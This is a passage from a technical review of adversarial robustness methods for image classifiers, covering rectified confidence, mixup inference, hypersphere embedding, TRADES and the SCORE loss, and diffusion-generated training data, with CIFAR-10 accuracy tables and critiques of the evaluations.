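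They compared confidence, the highest probability the network assigns to any class, with "true confidence", the probability it assigns to the correct class. If a network assigns a photograph of a dog 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", its confidence is 0.7 and its true confidence is 0.2. When confidence exceeds one half, true confidence is above one half if the answer is right and below it if the answer is wrong, so the two numbers together would identify every mistake among these predictions.

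Computing true confidence requires the correct label, so a small additional network learns to estimate true confidence without it. The network outputs a correction A between 0 and 1, and multiplying the confidence by A gives a "rectified confidence". For the dog, the ideal A is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence provably falls on the correct side of one half. With ξ = 0.1, A may be off by up to 0.05 and the confidence must exceed about 0.53.

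The theorem's guarantee depends on A being accurate. An attacker who can make A inaccurate escapes the guarantee, and nobody can check A's accuracy on a new image without the label. Responding to Tramèr's argument, Pang and colleagues estimated that learning A to within ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as a classification task with 20 classes, and so feasible for roughly 70–90% of CIFAR test images. That estimate covers ordinary images. They acknowledge that keeping A accurate under every small change amounts to training a certified classifier, which is the kind of difficulty Tramèr had described.

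The measured gains were small. The authors set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correct answers and ran PGD with 100 steps at ε = 8/255. Accuracy on the accepted images was 58.2% with rectified confidence and 57.3% with plain confidence. In their experiments, only about half of the adversarial images met the theorem's conditions. They also designed attacks that targeted the classifier and the rejection score together, and their method outperformed the alternatives they tested.

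The same experiments tested the kernel-density detector that Pang and Zhu had relied on in 2017, but on a network adversarially trained with ordinary cross-entropy, not the reverse loss. The detector's AUC for separating right from wrong answers under attack was 58.8, compared with 76.8 for plain confidence, which every classifier already provides.

### Mixup inference

In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) tried to recover the right label for an altered image by changing the network's input at test time. The method builds on mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% truck has the target 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "truck". A network trained this way learns to change its output roughly linearly as one image is blended into another.

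Mixup inference blends the input x with clean images x_s drawn at random:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x_s

The network processes each blend, and the system averages the outputs, over 30 blends in the authors' main experiments. If x is an original image x₀ plus an adversarial change δ, then

x̃ = λx₀ + (1 − λ)x_s + λδ

Pang and Zhu expected mixing the input with other images to help in two ways. The first, perturbation shrinkage, reduces the size of the adversarial change. With λ = 0.5, a change of 8/255 becomes 4/255. This helps less than it seems to, because the original image fades by the same factor. The second, input transfer, makes the change act on a random blend, although the attacker computed it for x₀.

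The label of x_s matters too. One option is to draw x_s from the class that the network predicts for x. If the input is clean and the network behaves linearly, blending doesn't change the prediction. If the input is adversarial, the predicted class is wrong, and every x_s adds weight to the wrong answer. The other option is to draw x_s only from other classes. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, an ideally linear network then gives a clean image's true class 0.5 and each other class about 0.06, so the right answer still wins. For an adversarial image, no x_s supports the wrong label and one in nine comes from the true class. In experiments, the predicted-label version was better for detecting attacks and the other-label version was better for resisting them.

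They tested the method mainly against oblivious attacks. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under untargeted PGD at ε = 8/255. Interpolated adversarial training combines mixup with adversarial training.

| Training | Change to the input at test time | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | None | 93.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Mixup | Random cropping | 83.3 | 31.2 | 28.3 |
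| Mixup | Other-label blending | 83.9 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Interpolated adversarial | None | 89.7 | 46.7 | 42.5 |
| Interpolated adversarial | Gaussian noise | 84.7 | 55.6 | 53.5 |
| Interpolated adversarial | Random cropping | 83.9 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| Interpolated adversarial | Other-label blending | 84.2 | 64.5 | 63.3 |

Blending raised accuracy under PGD-10 by 22.5 points for the mixup network and 17.8 points for the interpolated one. But almost any random disturbance helps against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Adding noise helped the interpolated network half as much as blending did, and random cropping helped the mixup network more than blending did. Training also mattered, since blending brought an ordinarily trained network to only 7.4% accuracy under PGD-10.

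Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which accuracy for the interpolated network fell to roughly 57%. Tramèr and colleagues thought this suspiciously close to the result of the oblivious attack, because an adaptive attack should normally lower accuracy much further. The original paper's appendix describes an attack that averages gradients over many blends, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the code instead computed separate changes to the image and averaged those.

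The system's answer depends on the average output over many blends. An attacker can target this average directly because it is a smooth function of the input and averaging largely cancels the randomness. Averaging the changes produced by separate weak attacks doesn't make a strong attack. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the complete system, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending. They expected attacks using more computation to lower the system's accuracy further. Blending also reduced clean accuracy by 5.5 points and required the network to process dozens of images for every prediction.

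## Changing the objective of adversarial training

In later tests of the center loss and mixup inference, the only robustness left came from adversarial training. Hypersphere embedding and the self-consistent robust error (SCORE) build on adversarial training from the start.

### Logits as cosines

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, borrowed a technique from face recognition. Without the bias b, the logit of class i is the inner product of its weight vector Wᵢ and the feature vector z, which equals ‖Wᵢ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between them. The method divides both vectors by their lengths, so that only cos θᵢ remains. The training loss is then

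L = −log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(s cos θᵢ) ) ]

The margin m, set to 0.2, makes training harder than the test. If the true class has a cosine of 0.6 and the best wrong class 0.5, the network classifies the input correctly, but the loss lowers the true class's cosine to 0.4, which is below the wrong class's 0.5. The scale s, set to 15, lets the network assign high probabilities. Cosines never exceed 1, so without scaling, a softmax over ten classes gives the true class a probability of only 25%, even when the class directions form a simplex and z points exactly along the true one.

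Fixing the lengths should strengthen the attack used in training. To change the label from y to j, PGD lowers the difference between their logits, ‖W_y − W_j‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between z and W_y − W_j. It can do so by shortening z or by turning it, but only turning can change the label, because the label flips when cos θ changes sign. With the length of z fixed, PGD can lower the difference only by turning z. Pang and colleagues found that two PGD steps reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 50.4%, while two steps computed with normalised features reduced it to 33.8%.

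Ordinary cross-entropy wastes part of each weight update in the same way. A network can lower its loss on an image it already classifies correctly by making z longer, so easy images keep affecting the weights. A cosine can't rise above 1, so more of the update comes from hard images, which in adversarial training are mostly the altered ones. However, the cosine changes fastest at 90 degrees, at the boundary, so altered images far past it have less influence. Pang, Zhu and their coauthors also tried replacing cos θ with −θ, whose slope is constant.

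### How much of the gain survives

Their main CIFAR-10 tests used WRN-34-10, a 34-layer residual network ten times the usual width. Hypersphere embedding raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 53.97% to 59.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.75% to 86.19%. Under PGD with 500 steps, accuracy rose from 51.63% to 57.59%, a gain of 6.0 points. They then ran an adaptive version of the 500-step attack that maximised the training loss, including its scale and margin, which lowered accuracy to 52.54% and reduced the gain to 0.9 points.

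The missing scale probably explains the difference. The gradient of cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability. If the cosines of two wrong classes differ by 0.2, the ratio of their softmax weights is 1.2 with raw cosines and 20 when the cosines are multiplied by 15. An attack on the raw cosines therefore targets all nine wrong classes, while the scaled attack concentrates on the nearest one. The paper's ablation fits this explanation. Only normalising both the features and the weights confines the logits to the range from −1 to 1, and accuracy under PGD-20 was 59.0% with both normalised, compared with 54.5% with only the features normalised and 53.9% with only the weights. Accuracy under the query-based attack SPSA was also almost the same after 80 iterations with the method (66.0%) as without it (65.7%).

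The larger WRN-34-20 reached 53.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, at the time the best published figure for a network trained without additional data. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), by largely the same group, provides a fair baseline for this result. It compared the settings of some twenty adversarial training methods and found that they varied widely. One of these settings was weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased WRN-34-10's AutoAttack accuracy from 46.4% to 52.2% and barely affected clean accuracy. This gain is several times the gain from hypersphere embedding.

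Another group, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), provides a comparison in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations*. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent. Its first two rows combine figures from the two 2020 papers, at the same weight decay. The next part explains TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

| Source and network | Training | Without embedding | With embedding |
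|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | Standard adversarial | 52.19 | 53.16 |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-20 | Standard adversarial | 53.26 | 53.74 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | Standard adversarial | 51.80 | 51.65 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 53.06 | 52.11 |

The differences range from a gain of about one point to a loss of about one point, so hypersphere embedding has little effect on robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES on WRN-34-20 with the higher weight decay and got 54.39%, which beats the hypersphere result without any change to the loss.

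Fakorede and colleagues tried to make better use of the angles by adding two terms. The first shrinks the angle between an altered image's features and its class's weight vector, and the second pushes neighbouring class vectors apart. Their method reached 64.0% accuracy under PGD-20 but 52.69% under AutoAttack, still below plain TRADES. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, it beat TRADES by 25.3% to 24.7%. Almost all the benefit came from the first term, which on its own raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.97% to 53.10%. The second term on its own added only 0.2 points. In the center-loss experiments, too, the pull towards a class centre mattered more than the spacing of the centres.

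### TRADES and the usual robust error

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019 to control this exchange. It minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy, and x′ ranges over all images within the perturbation budget. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), measures how far the probabilities Q are from P. The first term rewards accuracy on the original image, and the second penalises any change in the output when that image is perturbed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, raising β made the network more robust and less accurate.

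In the SCORE paper, Pang and colleagues argued that part of this exchange comes from a badly chosen definition. Let p(y|x) be the true label probabilities for an image and q(y|x) the network's. The two errors are

Usual robust error = average over x of [ max over x′ of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]

SCORE = average over x of [ max over x′ of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]

The usual error compares the network's output at x′ with the true probabilities at x, so it trains the network to give the same probabilities everywhere in the neighbourhood. SCORE's only change is to use the true probabilities at x′ instead, so the network's output can change wherever they do.

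An example with three equally common points, x = −1, 0 and 1, shows the difference. The true probabilities of label 1 at these points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The attacker can move a point by at most 1, and the absolute difference between probabilities replaces the KL divergence. The example compares a model that outputs the true probabilities with one that always outputs 0.5.

| Model | Usual error at −1, 0, 1 | Average | SCORE at −1, 0, 1 | Average |
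|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 |

The usual error is lower for the uninformative model than for the true probabilities. SCORE reverses this ranking, and the true probabilities always reach its minimum of zero, which is why it is called self-consistent. A small network trained on 60,000 samples of a similar one-dimensional problem learned too flat a curve with the usual error, but came close to the true curve with SCORE.

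### From the definition to a training loss

SCORE can't be used directly as a training objective with real images, because finding the worst x′ requires knowing how the true label probabilities change as the pixels change, and a data set provides only one label per image. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the missing gradients with a generative method, but the estimates were too noisy.

They turned to a bound instead. If D is a true distance, meaning that it is symmetric and that a detour through a third point is never shorter, then

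|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

R is the usual robust error measured with D, and C is the average over images of the largest D(p(y|x), p(y|x′)), the most that the true label distribution changes within the budget. The upper limit follows from the triangle inequality, since the distance from p(y|x′) to q(y|x′) is at most the distance from p(y|x′) to p(y|x) plus the distance from p(y|x) to q(y|x′). In the three-point case, C is 0.3. The constant model has R = 0.2, so its SCORE must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and it is 0.3.

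The bound also suggests an explanation for robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training. While R is large, reducing it lowers the ceiling on SCORE. Once R drops below C, the floor C − R starts to rise, and the network becomes smoother than the truth. Pang, Zhu and their co-authors demonstrated this turning point in their one-dimensional problem but don't regard the explanation as conclusive. The explanation doesn't depend on the size of the training set, which matters a great deal in practice.

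KL divergence is not a distance, so Zhu and Pang looked for a replacement. Training with true distances worked poorly. With the sum of absolute differences, ResNet-18, a small residual network, reached at best 47.8% accuracy under the PGD-10 attack, compared with 53.0% for KL divergence. Squared error, Σ (P − Q)², reached 54.6%. It is not a distance either, but its square root is, and a version of the bound still holds.

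The theory gives little reason to expect squared error to do better than KL. The new loss still compares the truth at x with the output at x′, the comparison that SCORE was meant to correct. The paper also derives a similar bound for KL, using Pinsker's inequality, which limits the absolute differences between two distributions by their KL divergence. Squared error may work better simply because it never exceeds 2 between two lists of probabilities, whereas KL can grow without limit, so a few images the model can't learn to classify can't dominate training.

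The measured improvements are mostly in clean accuracy. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 figures average five runs, and the squared-error versions also clip the loss at a fixed threshold. The training data for the WRN-70-16 networks included a million synthetic images.

| Network and training | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial | KL | 82.46 | 48.39 |
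| ResNet-18, standard adversarial | Squared error | 82.80 | 49.63 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | KL | 81.47 | 49.14 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | Squared error | 83.75 | 49.57 |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES | KL | 86.94 | 63.58 |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES | Squared error | 88.57 | 63.74 |

The ResNet-18 comparison is convincing because both versions of TRADES used β = 6 and the gain of 2.3 points in clean accuracy (2.0 without clipping) is far larger than the variation between runs. The evidence from large networks is weaker because Pang and colleagues also lowered β, to 4 in the last row. On the smaller WRN-28-10, squared error with β = 6 gave 86.6% clean accuracy, against 86.0% for the KL network, and lowering β to 4 added another 1.3 points. The KL networks, which Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues had developed, also did better with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Pang and colleagues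 left CutMix out because its effect seemed to depend on the implementation. With CutMix, the KL version of WRN-70-16 had 88.54% clean and 64.20% robust accuracy, which cancels the advantage of squared error.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and its robustness is inherent. *VanillaBench* summarises their analysis as showing that the trade-off is not just a result of poor training. Other researchers, including David Stutz and colleagues the same year, argued that a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

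Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the data. If the middle probability in the three-point case is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the most likely labels are 0, 1 and 1. A classifier that returns these labels is as accurate as possible, but an attacker can change its answer at −1 and at 0. A classifier that always answers 1 is wrong only at −1, even under attack. The more accurate classifier is therefore less robust by the usual test, whatever training loss is used.

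Pang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the most likely label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, even if its probability changes. Under that assumption, counting wrong labels gives the same result whichever definition one uses, so they could keep AutoAttack as their test. A classifier that always returns the most likely label would also be optimal on both clean and attacked images. Any conflict between accuracy on the two must then come from training, through either the loss or a shortage of data.

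SCORE addresses the loss, which may be only a small part of the problem. The bound implies that the two errors differ by at most C. People rarely notice a perturbation of 8/255, so the true label probabilities of most photographs should hardly change within that budget. C would then be close to zero, and the new definition would have little to correct. The authors say C can't be computed precisely in practice, though they expect it to be larger for more complex data. They also acknowledge that too little training data can cause a trade-off even under SCORE.

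### What raised robust accuracy afterwards

Later results suggest that training data matters. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), Pang and a different group of co-authors trained on images from a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. The diffusion model was itself trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. With a million of its images, WRN-70-16 reached 91.98% clean and 65.54% robust accuracy, both higher than the SCORE network's, which had trained on as many images from an older generator. With 50 million images and five times as many passes through the data, WRN-70-16 reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

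Wang and colleagues varied the ingredients separately on WRN-28-10:

- **Number of images.** Without synthetic images, the best AutoAttack accuracy during training was 54.4%. It was 58.9% with 100,000 images, 63.4% with a million and 64.5% with 50 million.
- **Length of training.** With 20 million images, training six times as long raised the result from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without synthetic images, doubling the length lowered it.
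- **Image quality.** Cutting the generator from 20 steps to 5 made the images much less realistic and lowered robust accuracy from 63.4% to 57.8%.

Synthetic images also removed robust overfitting. Without them, the network ended training 9.1 points below its best result, while with a million of them it finished at its best result. This could fit the SCORE account if the extra images keep the training error from falling below C, but a lack of data explains the overfitting just as well. At the reported ten minutes per pass, training the best network took about two weeks on eight A100 graphics processors.

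The squared-error loss did not become the standard, even in Pang's later work. Wang, Pang and colleagues used TRADES with KL divergence and β = 5. In their tests, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and reduced robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. The SCORE paper also found that a low β raised clean accuracy with little loss of robust accuracy, so this gain doesn't depend on squared error.

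By July 2026, according to *VanillaBench*, RobustBench had no entry newer than 2024. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 was 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy, from a network by Sajjad Amini and colleagues that makes the features of an already trained model sparser. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues first, and the top entry in April 2026 had 73.71%. The rankings probably differ because RobustBench ranks a model by a lower figure when someone has found a stronger attack, while *VanillaBench* uses only AutoAttack. Both networks have 94 layers, compared with 70 for Wang and colleagues' best.

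Adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy, though by less than it once did. Wang and colleagues' most robust WRN-28-10 classified 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 72.6% and 80.5%. *VanillaBench* found 41 robust CIFAR-10 models whose architectures had a known accuracy under ordinary training. All 41 fell short of that accuracy, by 7.9 points on average and at least 2.2.

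Diffusion models may help adversarial training in ways other than supplying extra images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to align their features with a diffusion model's internal representations, which are partly robust. This improved adversarial training across the data sets and settings tested. The method shapes the features directly, like the Tsinghua group's early methods, but it takes the target from a model trained on images rather than from a formula.
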